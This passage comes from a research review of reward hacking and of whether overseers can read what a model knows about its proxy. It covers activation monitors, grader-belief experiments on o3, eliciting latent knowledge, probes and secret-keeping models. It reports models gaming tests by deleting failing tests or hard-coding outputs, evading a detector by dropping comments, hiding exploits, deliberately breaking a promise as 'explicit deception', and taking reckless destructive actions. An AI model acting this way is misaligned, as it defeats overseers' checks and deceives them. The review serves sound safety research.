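Rewarding true correctness nearly stopped the hacking within 20 steps, but the model could still explain hacks when asked. After 80 steps, Beigi and colleagues restored the incomplete tests for one copy of the model. Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 the first time. Good behaviour under the corrected reward therefore did not show that the model had forgotten the loopholes.

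In three further copies of the model, Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes. Each copy switched to the remaining loophole, which accounted for 85 to 91% of its hacks. Each copy began explaining that exploit in its answers 12 to 17 steps before it began using it more often. Closing all three loopholes left the recognition rate at 73%.

Under the random reward, recognition fell back to about its level before the model learned to hack. Beigi and colleagues conclude that any coherent reward preserves the ability, while an incoherent one lets it decay. The mechanism is unclear, but random updates may gradually erase whatever the model learned most recently. These results come from the model's answers, not its activations, so the activations may still represent the distinction even if it became harder to elicit.

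Checkpoints that recognised and explained more hacks when asked about code also gave more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Both measures rose during training, which would by itself produce some correlation, although recognition rose about 45 steps earlier.

### Monitors that read a model's activations

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) describes a monitor trained to detect reward hacking from a model's activations while it writes. The researchers used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families. They fine-tuned one version of each model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained the monitor to tell the two versions' activations apart. When they tested it on versions fine-tuned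 on mixtures of both, it generally gave higher readings when the mixture contained more reward hacking. Its classifications also agreed fairly well with another language model's judgements of the finished answers.

The signal was strongest early in the written reasoning of Llama models, but in Qwen models it rose towards the end. A monitor that checked only one point in the reasoning could miss it.

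The labels in this experiment identify which version of a model wrote a text, not whether that text contains a hack, so the monitor could partly rely on other differences between the versions, such as style. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead labelled individual attempts at programming problems by a single model, Qwen3-8B. Their collection has 173,561 attempts, some honest and some with shortcuts such as deleting a failing test or writing the expected outputs into the program. They compared attempts at the same problem, so the monitor couldn't succeed by recognising which problems invite cheating.

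A monitor that used only activations ranked a shortcut above an honest attempt 98.7% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues added simple features of the finished files, the figure rose to 99.7%. But the file features alone reached 98.5%, so most of these shortcuts were visible in the code, and the activations of a model writing that code will reflect it. The activations are more useful before the code is complete. Three-quarters of the way through the model's final turn, the activation monitor still ranked the shortcut higher 94.9% of the time.

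What the monitor learned depended on which shortcuts counted as positive examples. On problems where the model could edit the tests, Jiang and colleagues trained some monitors to detect only successful exploits. These monitors ranked shortcut attempts above honest ones between 13 and 65% of the time, so some did much worse than guessing. They had learned to treat failed attempts to cheat as honest. Monitors trained to detect all shortcut attempts, including failed ones, ranked them correctly 96 to 99.8% of the time.

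Jiang and colleagues also trained the model with a penalty from a detector that used only the words in its code. The model learned to write shortcuts that the detector missed, largely by leaving out comments. An activation monitor that was not used in this training still flagged 96% of them. The model's activations therefore still separated shortcuts from honest attempts after training had removed most of the clues that the detector used.

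The model took these shortcuts mostly when the prompt allowed them. Under a neutral prompt, it took them in only 0.9% of attempts. The monitors also performed unevenly in new settings. On one outside set of problems, the monitor that did best in the original tests fell to 63%, while another version reached 92%.

Developers have reported related signals in much larger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are two configurations of one model, reports that the model occasionally took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Analysis of its activations indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. The model also often reasoned about being graded, sometimes without this appearing in its written reasoning.

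*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises further results on Claude Fable 5. Linear probes could distinguish more hackable training tasks from less hackable ones, and this difference in the activations grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The paper also describes an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. This behaviour makes sense only if the model represents the hidden tests as separate from the task.

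### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model whose goal is to satisfy its developers behaves the same as one whose goal is to satisfy its grader whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two by changing a model's beliefs. They fine-tuned it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe what different parties prefer. The documents never show an AI system acting on those preferences.

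In one test, a copy of the model learned that OpenAI's automated grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. Python treats the two the same, so nothing else favours either choice. If swapping the preferences changes which marks the model uses, then it distinguishes the grader from the leadership, and the direction of the change shows whose preference carries more weight.

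The contrast is necessary because when Højmark and colleagues taught models about a single party's preference, some inferred that everyone else shared it. They also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It identified the right party in most cases, but it was unreliable for the model trained to please users, which still leaned towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

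They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's average advantage over each of the other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The balance among the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

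The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish the work.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completing the task | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late o3 | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave the leadership the opposite preference. In one transcript, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, but that the grader would look only at the tests. It called its plan "explicit deception" and then carried it out. Højmark and colleagues selected that transcript as an illustration, but the percentages come from about 300 attempts per condition. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

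Models that had learned to cheat by editing their test files also gave the grader more weight. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two such models. For the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift in favour of the grader on a simple style choice was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The invented documents didn't mention editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that way of cheating.

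These experiments show that the models can distinguish what the grader rewards from what the developers want, and act on the former. They don't show how accurately o3 represented the real differences between its grader and its developers' intentions, because the documents supplied the differences. The o3 results also come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to refine the documents extensively to get reliable results, so if the method finds no effect in a new model, the documents may be the reason.

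### What pretraining adds

The CoinRun agents and the mouse learned almost everything they represented from a single reward. A language model learns to predict a vast amount of text before proxy training begins, and predicting much of that text requires distinctions that the proxy doesn't.

Suppose an online forum contains the faulty list program, followed by a reply pointing out its fault. A model that represents the fault can predict the reply better than one that represents only what the program looks like. The same information helps a model predict bug reports and code reviews. Representing the distinction between a measure and its purpose also helps it predict text, because people often write about tests that miss faults and students who learn only what will be in the exam.

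Pretraining is therefore more like the varied requests in Wentworth's theorem than like a single test score. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a language model represents every fault, since no model predicts text perfectly. But it helps explain why a model may already represent correctness in a usable form when proxy training starts.

The distinction then disappears only if proxy training removes it, and a reward for passing tests creates little pressure to do that. In Sevetlidis's wider network, most of the species information survived family training. But the experiments on shape and colour show that training can also weaken features the task doesn't require, so the distinction is likely, but not certain, to survive.

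Proxy training may even strengthen a model's distinction between the proxy and the intended objective. A model that can't solve a problem earns more if it recognises this and uses a loophole, so training rewards it for assessing its own program and predicting what the tests will accept. This incentive would explain the order in which the abilities appeared in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues. Accidental false positives create no such incentive, because a model that submits the faulty list program earns the full reward whether or not it has detected the fault. Training on the proxy should therefore improve its recognition of deliberate exploits more than its recognition of accidental errors.

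Beigi and colleagues also compared models of different sizes and families. After the same training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters recognised and explained only 10% of the known hacks and rarely hacked, while one with 7 billion recognised and explained 62%. Base models of similar size from the Llama and OLMo families, which had less code in their pretraining, performed about as well as Qwen. In all three families, versions further trained to follow instructions scored higher than the base models. The Llama version scored highest, at 82%, but hacked less than the other two instruction-tuned models, so a model that knows more about exploiting the tests does not always exploit them more.

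Comparing models of different sizes gives only indirect evidence that pretraining plays a role, because a larger model has more capacity as well as more knowledge. A direct test would compare a pretrained model with one of the same architecture that started from random weights, but the untrained model would almost never write a program that passed a test, so it would have hardly any reward to learn from. The experiments with invented documents come closer to a direct test, because training on text alone taught models to distinguish between two parties' preferences, and that distinction then affected how they wrote code.

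Pretraining can supply only distinctions that the text reflects and that the model is able to learn. If a model could never tell that starting from zero is a mistake, there is no such knowledge for proxy training to preserve. The same is true of a company's unwritten conventions.

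## Whether overseers can read a distinction that the model keeps

If h(x) is the same for the faulty list program and a correct one, no instrument attached to the model can tell them apart. If h(x) differs, an overseer still needs a rule for translating h(x) into "correct" or "faulty". The overseer can compare rules only on programs already known to be correct or faulty, and two rules may agree on all of those but disagree on the faulty list program. The overseer therefore faces a second identifiability problem, in which the unknown is how to read the model.

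### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named this problem and gave the standard example of it. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating many devices. At its core, a predictor uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would rate highly.

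Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The proxy is that the diamond looks safe on camera, the intended objective is that it is safe, and this plan is a distinguishing input. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor that forecasts the footage correctly must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state, because the tampering produces the footage.

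They consider adding a reporter, a second head that reads the predictor's state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can't supply correct answers for plans that fool them, so they would train the reporter on simpler cases, in which any theft or tampering is obvious. At least two reporters would answer every training question correctly:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor's state represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
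- The human simulator works out what the camera will show, and then what a person who saw that footage would believe.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when the footage would fool a person. In that case, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If tampering fooled the people who wrote some of the training answers, the human simulator fits the training data better because it reproduces their mistakes.

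### Why harder questions and simpler reporters may not help

Adding more simple cases doesn't help distinguish the two reporters, because both answer them correctly. Harder cases help up to a point. One person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and then record what really happened. That would rule out a reporter that simulates the second person, but not one that simulates a very thorough person who checks for every trick a human operator could think of. Such a reporter would fail only when the tampering relies on something no person understands, such as an unknown physical effect in the camera's electronics. AI assistants could help people understand more, but a reporter could simulate people with those assistants. Christiano and colleagues think that training may give the predictor knowledge that even assisted people could not acquire with similar resources.

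If the data fit both reporters, inductive bias decides between them. A bias toward simplicity may favour the direct translator when the predictor's concepts are close to human ones, because the translator only has to locate a few human concepts in the predictor's state, whereas the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. The size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor, but translation gets more complicated as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones, and beyond some point the human simulator is simpler. For example, if the predictor represented the vault as a collection of atoms, the translator would need a rule for deciding which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond in a vault.

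Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters that take a long time to compute. They find this more promising because a translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. However, they leave open whether any set of training questions would make translation the faster method.

The problem may be worse with language models, because learning from human writing trains them extensively to predict what a person would say about a program. If a reviewer's likely verdict is easier to compute from h(x) than the program's correctness is, the bias towards easy features that Hermann and Lampinen found in image classifiers would favour the human simulator.

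### Proposals and counterexamples

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had posed the problem, offered prizes for training methods that survived every counterexample it had published. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes, and new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

One winning proposal was to require continuity. Suppose a thief repeatedly tries to put up the screen, first in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The world barely changes between the last visible attempt and the first invisible one, so the direct translator's answers barely change, but the human simulator's answer switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's state has hardly changed.

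The counterexample is a predictor in which a small change of state can greatly change the meaning. If it stored its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" would reverse a fact. An accurate translator's answers would then have to change sharply too, and the penalty might be larger for it than for the simulator.

Another proposal was to train a reporter on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to simulate an evaluator who is somewhat better than the best one in the data but can still be fooled. Labelling each judgement with the evaluator's level of care would teach the reporter how judgements depend on that level, but no training example shows what to do at a level that no real evaluator reaches. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. During training,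 developers tell the model how reliable its oversight is. When the model is used, they ask for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would want. The same objection applies, since none of the training feedback comes from an ideal evaluator.

These counterexamples are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues look for them because they want a method that works however the predictor reasons. A proposal with a counterexample might still work on the models that developers actually train.

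### A formal version

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show which variables influence which others. Chance events, an agent's decisions and its reward each have their own kind of node. In the paper's coding example, Y is whether a program is correct, D is the agent's answer, and E is an evaluator's verdict. The reward is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. If the evaluator can't observe Y directly, Y affects the reward only through the evidence the evaluator relies on.

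An answer is truthful if D = Y. It is honest if it is the value of Y that the agent considers most probable, given what it observes. Honesty therefore depends on the agent's model of the world, which may be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that truthful and honest answers are the same for an agent that is capable enough and observes enough to determine Y, so rewarding true answers would reward honest ones. But developers can reward only answers that the evaluator believes to be true.

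Suppose the evaluator is an engineer who approves 80% of the programs that wrongly start from zero. For such a program, the answer "correct" earns a reward 80% of the time and "faulty" only 20%, so a capable agent answers "correct" even if it represents the fault. If the engineer missed the fault only 30% of the time, the honest answer, "faulty", would earn more. Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistakes learnable when the agent's best prediction of the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth, as in the 80% case. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that earns the highest possible training reward is dishonest.

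Their main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The goals "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator would conclude" then lead to the same answers in every training situation. A training method that does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training may therefore produce an agent with either goal. The same reasoning applies to reward functions in the same group of the invariance partition.

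The "impossibility" in the paper's title means that such a method cannot guarantee an honest agent. The theorem does not give the probability of getting a dishonest one. In real training, inductive bias makes some agents more likely than others, and a method that used the agent's internal states could also distinguish between honest and dishonest agents. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. This sets aside the mismatch between human concepts and the predictor's, which is the focus of Christiano and colleagues.

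### Where a probe's labels come from

A supervised probe is a small reporter and has the same problem. It learns from correctly labelled programs, so the overseer must already have some way of telling which programs are faulty. The probe can then extend that method to new programs with little effort, or give a warning before a program is finished. If the labels come from an engineer who always misses one kind of fault, the probe may learn to detect whether a program looks correct to that engineer rather than whether it is correct.

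Even with correct labels, a probe may rely on clues that correlate with the distinction in its training examples. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that use a language model's hidden states to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe got all parts of the classification right for 94% of ordinary requests, but for only 60% of requests with misleading wording. Classifiers that used only the text fell further, from 83–86% to 36–39%. The hidden states therefore contained more than surface clues, although the probe relied partly on such clues.

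A successful probe may also add little to what the model's output already reveals. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) studies models that give yes-or-no verdicts on tasks with exact labels. Before a model answers, it assigns one score to "yes" and another to "no". The gap between these scores ranked valid cases above invalid ones with an accuracy of 0.89 to 0.98, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe improved on this by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models often gave wrong verdicts because they switched from "no" to "yes" at the wrong gap, and adjusting that one threshold corrected the verdicts. An overseer who could see the scores would not have needed a probe. The paper also found that labels based on rules of thumb rather than exact checks can make a probe appear to find hidden knowledge when it has not.

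### Models that keep a secret

Researchers can test their methods on a model that hides something they put there. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to play a word-guessing game based on Taboo. Each version gave hints about its own secret word without stating it. The word never appeared in the training data, so the model had to infer it from examples of hints.

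The researchers compared methods that use only the model's text with two that read its hidden states. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an earlier hidden state to see which words would score highest. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. The table shows how often each method found a version's word in at least one of ten attempts.

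| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% |
| Asking with prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret word is", after a few turns of the game | 70% |
| Having another language model guess from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% |

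The word was therefore often readable from the hidden states of a model that would not output it. But the most successful method used only the hints, which are meant to reveal the word.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, adding models that secretly followed an encoded instruction and models that behaved as if they knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. The researchers told the auditor, a smaller language model, what kind of secret to look for. The best methods again used only text. Writing the start of the model's reply, or having it write the user's side of the conversation, revealed the instruction or the gender more than 90% of the time. Reading hidden states usually helped the auditor too, but less.

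A model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret, so the secret is often missing from the hidden states that the auditor reads. The training data also affect how well this method works. For an earlier draft, the researchers trained the word-game and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations, which made the secret so prominent in the hidden states that reading them worked unrealistically well.

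In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built something closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. Its million or so training examples concerned things the researchers could check, such as the text around the activations or the instructions the model had received. The researchers then tested whether it could find secrets in fine-tuned models whose activations were not in its training data. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading hidden states, and identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

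These results show that a reporter can generalise beyond the questions it trained on, but not that an overseer could rely on one. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly and gives an answer even when it has little basis for one. An overseer who didn't already know the secret word couldn't tell which 21% of the answers were right. An oracle may also fail on specific concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with such blind spots, and separates what an activation represents from what the oracle can put into words.

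*MechELK* (2026) reports a higher figure for a method that combines sparse autoencoders with interventions on the model. The method identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. But researchers can count such cases only if they know the right answers. The same is true of all these experiments, so none of them tests whether a reader trained on facts people can check also works on facts they can't.

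### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

Many overseers can't inspect an agent's activations and have only a record of what it did. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what such a record implies about the agent's choices after conditions change. They assume that the agent picks the action with the best expected outcome according to its own causal model. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each action are correct in the training environment. The observer knows how often each outcome followed each action in that environment, but not the agent's causal model.

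In their example, an agent chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients had a certain blood pressure, z. Among them, A always worked and B worked half the time. Doctors now want to use the agent for patients who all take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at z. It seems obvious that the agent will choose A.

But the observer doesn't know what the agent believes about the other 60% of patients, who never had blood pressure z in training. A worked at z for 40% of all patients, so the agent must put its success rate between 0.4 and 1. B worked at z for 20% of all patients and failed for another 20%, so the agent must put its success rate between 0.2 and 0.8. These ranges overlap, and Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the record. In one, A has a success rate of 0.8 and B has a rate of 0.2. In the other, A has a rate of 0.4 and B has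 a rate of 0.8.

In general, the agent's expected advantage from choosing A over B is at least

P_A(z, success) + P_B(z, failure) − 1,

where P_A(z, success) is the fraction of all training cases under A that had condition z and ended well, and P_B(z, failure) is the fraction under B that had z and ended badly. The observer can rule out B only if this number is above zero. Here it is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. If 90% of the patients had had blood pressure z, with the same success rates among them, it would have been 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35, and the observer could have predicted A.

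When the action doesn't affect whether z occurs, the number can be positive only if z held in more than half of the training cases. If z never occurred in training, the number is −1, and the record rules out nothing. An overseer who has seen a coding agent tested only on positive numbers is in this position when the tests start to include negative numbers.

Records from environments where someone has already fixed some of the changed variables can narrow the range and never widen it. Information about causal structure can also narrow it. If the observer knew that nothing else influenced both blood pressure and recovery, and the agent's model reflected this, the observer could learn from the patients with blood pressure z what the agent expects for everyone. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and the observer doesn't know how the agent will interpret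 this, no past behaviour rules out any choice.

The bound also depends on the observer knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues relax this assumption by supposing the agent has adopted its own measure of health, which counts at least 90% of real recoveries as recoveries. The lower limit on A's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent's measure relates to real recovery, the limit falls to −1. Past behaviour is therefore least informative when the overseer suspects the agent has learned a proxy but doesn't know which one.

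### When a misspecified reward becomes invisible

These results lend some support to the claim that a mistake in the reward eventually becomes invisible to overseers. The claim holds only if overseers cannot check the outcome except through the model or misleading evidence. This condition fails for the faulty list program, which anyone can run on negative numbers, and for the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, where a complete set of tests exposed the programs that exploited the incomplete one. It holds in the vault, where people see only the camera footage, and it would hold for faults that no available test or reviewer can find.

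The model's internal state must also fail to reveal the mistake. It may fail to do so because it doesn't distinguish the proxy from the intended objective. This is certainly the case when the input never contained the information needed to tell them apart, and it is nearly the case in some small networks trained from scratch. There is little evidence that pretrained language models lose the distinction. In the coding experiment just mentioned, training on the flawed reward made the gap between passing the tests and solving the task easier to read from the model's internal state.

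The other possibility is that the state contains the distinction but the overseers misread it. Friedl and colleagues prove that this can happen when a reporter learns only from evaluators' verdicts. The closest experimental evidence comes from the late checkpoint of o3, which kept or broke its promises largely according to what it had learned about its grader. This shows that a model can follow an evaluator's standard instead of being honest, but the researchers could see it doing so. An experiment in which overseers misread a distinction that the state contained would be hard to recognise, because nobody would have the labels to show that the reading was wrong.

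The claim is therefore plausible for particular distinctions that the evaluators get wrong and nobody can check independently, but much less plausible for a model as a whole. An overseer with labelled examples could train a probe to catch programs that end their tests early, and still have no probe for a fault that no one has noticed.

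## Whether a lost distinction can be restored

Suppose overseers discover that a coding model treats the faulty list program the same as a correct one. Whether they can repair the model depends on which parts of the system they can change.

Sevetlidis proves that if the frozen representation h(x) is the same for both programs, no new head can separate them. Retraining the last layer worked on Waterbirds only because the representation still contained information about the birds.

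If the developers can retrain the whole model, the loss doesn't have to be permanent. The program's text still contains the mistake, so h can learn to represent it. Changing the reward can also work quickly when a model has kept the distinction, as in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, where rewarding correctness nearly stopped the hacking within 20 steps.

Retraining on the same inputs can't restore a distinction that those inputs never contained. In the example of the two companies with private libraries, the developers would have to add the library's code to the prompt.

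The loss of a distinction is therefore permanent only if the representation or the set of measurements stays fixed. In practice, the more important questions are how much new data a repair needs and whether anyone knows to collect it.

### How many distinguishing inputs retraining needs

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested how rare situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal can be before an agent learns the proxy. They used three simulated worlds in which a mouse moves through a maze. The mouse always received the true reward, but in most training levels a proxy goal led to the same behaviour.

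| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | the cheese is elsewhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | the cheese and the dish are apart |
| Keys and Chests | open chests, using one key each | collect keys | there are ten keys and only three chests |

Levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal made up between 0.001% and 10% of training, and the final test used only such levels. When the researchers sampled training levels at random, agents learned the true goal only if about 10% of the levels were of this kind in two of the worlds, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish.

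The paper's first theorem shows why a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction α of the levels are distinguishing, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly falls short of the best average return by at most α. Training never finds the exact optimum, so if it stops within ε of the best average return and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this agent.

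Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose choosing training levels by regret. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the average return. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret on that level, however rare such levels are. Minimax training looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest. The second theorem says that a policy within ε of this optimum is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the levels. It assumes that the agent observes which level it is in.

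In the experiments, one method stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained on them repeatedly. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also made small random edits to the stored levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. When ACCEL used the exact best return for each level, it succeeded in all three worlds even when only 0.001% of levels were distinguishing.

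That exact figure came from a program that solved each maze, but such a program is rarely possible in practice. An easier estimate takes the agent's best score so far on the level and subtracts its current average. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling. The agent seldom reached a high score by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate didn't reflect how much better the agent could have done.

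Selection by regret solves the problem of rarity, but it requires a reliable reward on the distinguishing levels. The faulty list program earns full marks, so its measured regret is zero and this method would never select it for more training.

### Learning several hypotheses at once

Another approach is to find several rules that fit the training data and then ask which one the designers meant. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) illustrate this in *Diversify and Disambiguate* with training pictures in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could fit these pictures by recognising either the animal or the background. One labelled picture of a cow in a desert would show which rule the designers meant.

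The DivDis method trains one network with two or more heads, each of which must predict the training labels correctly. The network also receives unlabelled pictures from the new setting, and training minimises the mutual information between the heads' predictions on them. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head could give the opposite of another head's answer while using the same feature. The developers then label a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most and keep the head that classifies the most of them correctly.

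Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had its usual background. With 16 extra labels, DivDis was 82.4% accurate on the worst group. A pair of independently trained networks reached 34.8%, because both relied on the same easy feature. On this dataset and a similar version of CelebA, DivDis with four labels also beat last-layer retraining with 128 labels.

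DivDis isn't always the best choice. On the original CelebA data, where gender only partly predicts hair colour, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. An existing method reached 81.1% when researchers tuned it using group labels, but only 40.6% when they tuned it for average accuracy.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied a similar idea to an agent. They call it concept extrapolation: the agent extends a concept learned in training to situations where its old definition no longer settles what to do. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward, and produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. One matched reaching the end of the level and the other getting the coin.

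A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two reward hypotheses. In another version, a person compared two pictures, each showing a situation that one of the hypotheses rated highly, and chose the right one. The agent then trained on the new levels with the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
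| Two hypotheses, averaged | 65.4% |
| Two hypotheses, one human choice | 71.7% |

The human choice supplied one bit of information, but the agent also needed the unlabelled levels to detect that the two hypotheses differed. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The algorithm belongs to the company Aligned AI, and the paper does not explain how the algorithm forms its hypotheses, so the result is hard to assess.

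Both methods require a person who can recognise the right answer. Anyone can tell a coin from a wall, but in the vault example, someone who sees only the camera footage could not tell which picture shows a safe diamond.

### Losses that later training may not reverse

A network's early training can limit what it learns later. In animals, a critical period is a stage of development when poor sensory input can do lasting damage. A child with a cataract in one eye, for example, may never see well with that eye if surgery comes too late.

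Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They trained networks on blurred images, then on clear ones for another 160 passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error rate was much higher than without any blur, up to three times as high. A blur that began later in training did little or no harm.

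Networks recovered quickly from training on upside-down images or with swapped labels. Replacing the images with random noise also did less damage than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about images from noise, but learns from blurred images that there is no fine detail.

They attribute the damage to a loss of plasticity, the ability to reorganise in response to new data. They measured this by estimating how strongly the output depends on each layer's weights. With clear images, the middle layers mattered most. Blurring shifted the dependence to the top layers. If the blur ended early, the network could shift it back, but if it ended later, the balance between layers hardly changed.

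*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes damage that looks more like a lost distinction. The networks had two visual inputs, one of which was blurry for a short time at the start of training. After further training with both inputs clear, the networks' units encoded information only from the input that had always been clear. The effect was stronger in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports critical periods in much simpler networks too, and traces them to depth and the structure of the data.

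It is unclear how far these results apply to proxies. Correcting swapped labels resembles correcting a bad reward, and networks trained on swapped labels recovered once the labels were corrected. But swapped labels still distinguish the classes, whereas weak tests give a correct program and a faulty one the same reward. Language models may be less vulnerable because they usually encounter the proxy after pretraining. Developers can retrain from random weights if they still have good data, though this is expensive for a large model.

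Knowledge that a model never acquired can be slow to add. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch after filtering out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The stronger of their two filters removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The resulting models did no better than chance on one set of questions about the topic and showed no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

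The researchers then trained the models on the missing subject. The models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times the training that the best methods for suppressing knowledge after pretraining could withstand. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted topic. It quickly stopped working even when the further training used unrelated encyclopedia articles. These results fit the idea that suppressed information is easier to restore than absent information.

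O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data, so the experiment shows that the knowledge is slow to restore, not that it is permanently lost.

The filtered models did well as soon as a question came with a passage that contained the answer. Similarly, a coding model that lacks a company's conventions may need only a prompt that states them.

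Filtering seems less effective against general tendencies, such as writing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works best for precise facts found in few documents. If so, filtering could durably keep a model from learning one company's conventions, but it would be much harder to keep the model from learning that a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.

### Why nobody may collect the missing data

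All these repairs require someone to know that a distinction is missing. Developers often decide what to label next by looking for inputs that make a model uncertain or that seem unlike its training data. If an input that distinguishes the proxy from the intended objective produces the same internal state as an ordinary input, the model shows no extra uncertainty. Nobody labels the input, so the next round of training leaves it out and the representation doesn't change.

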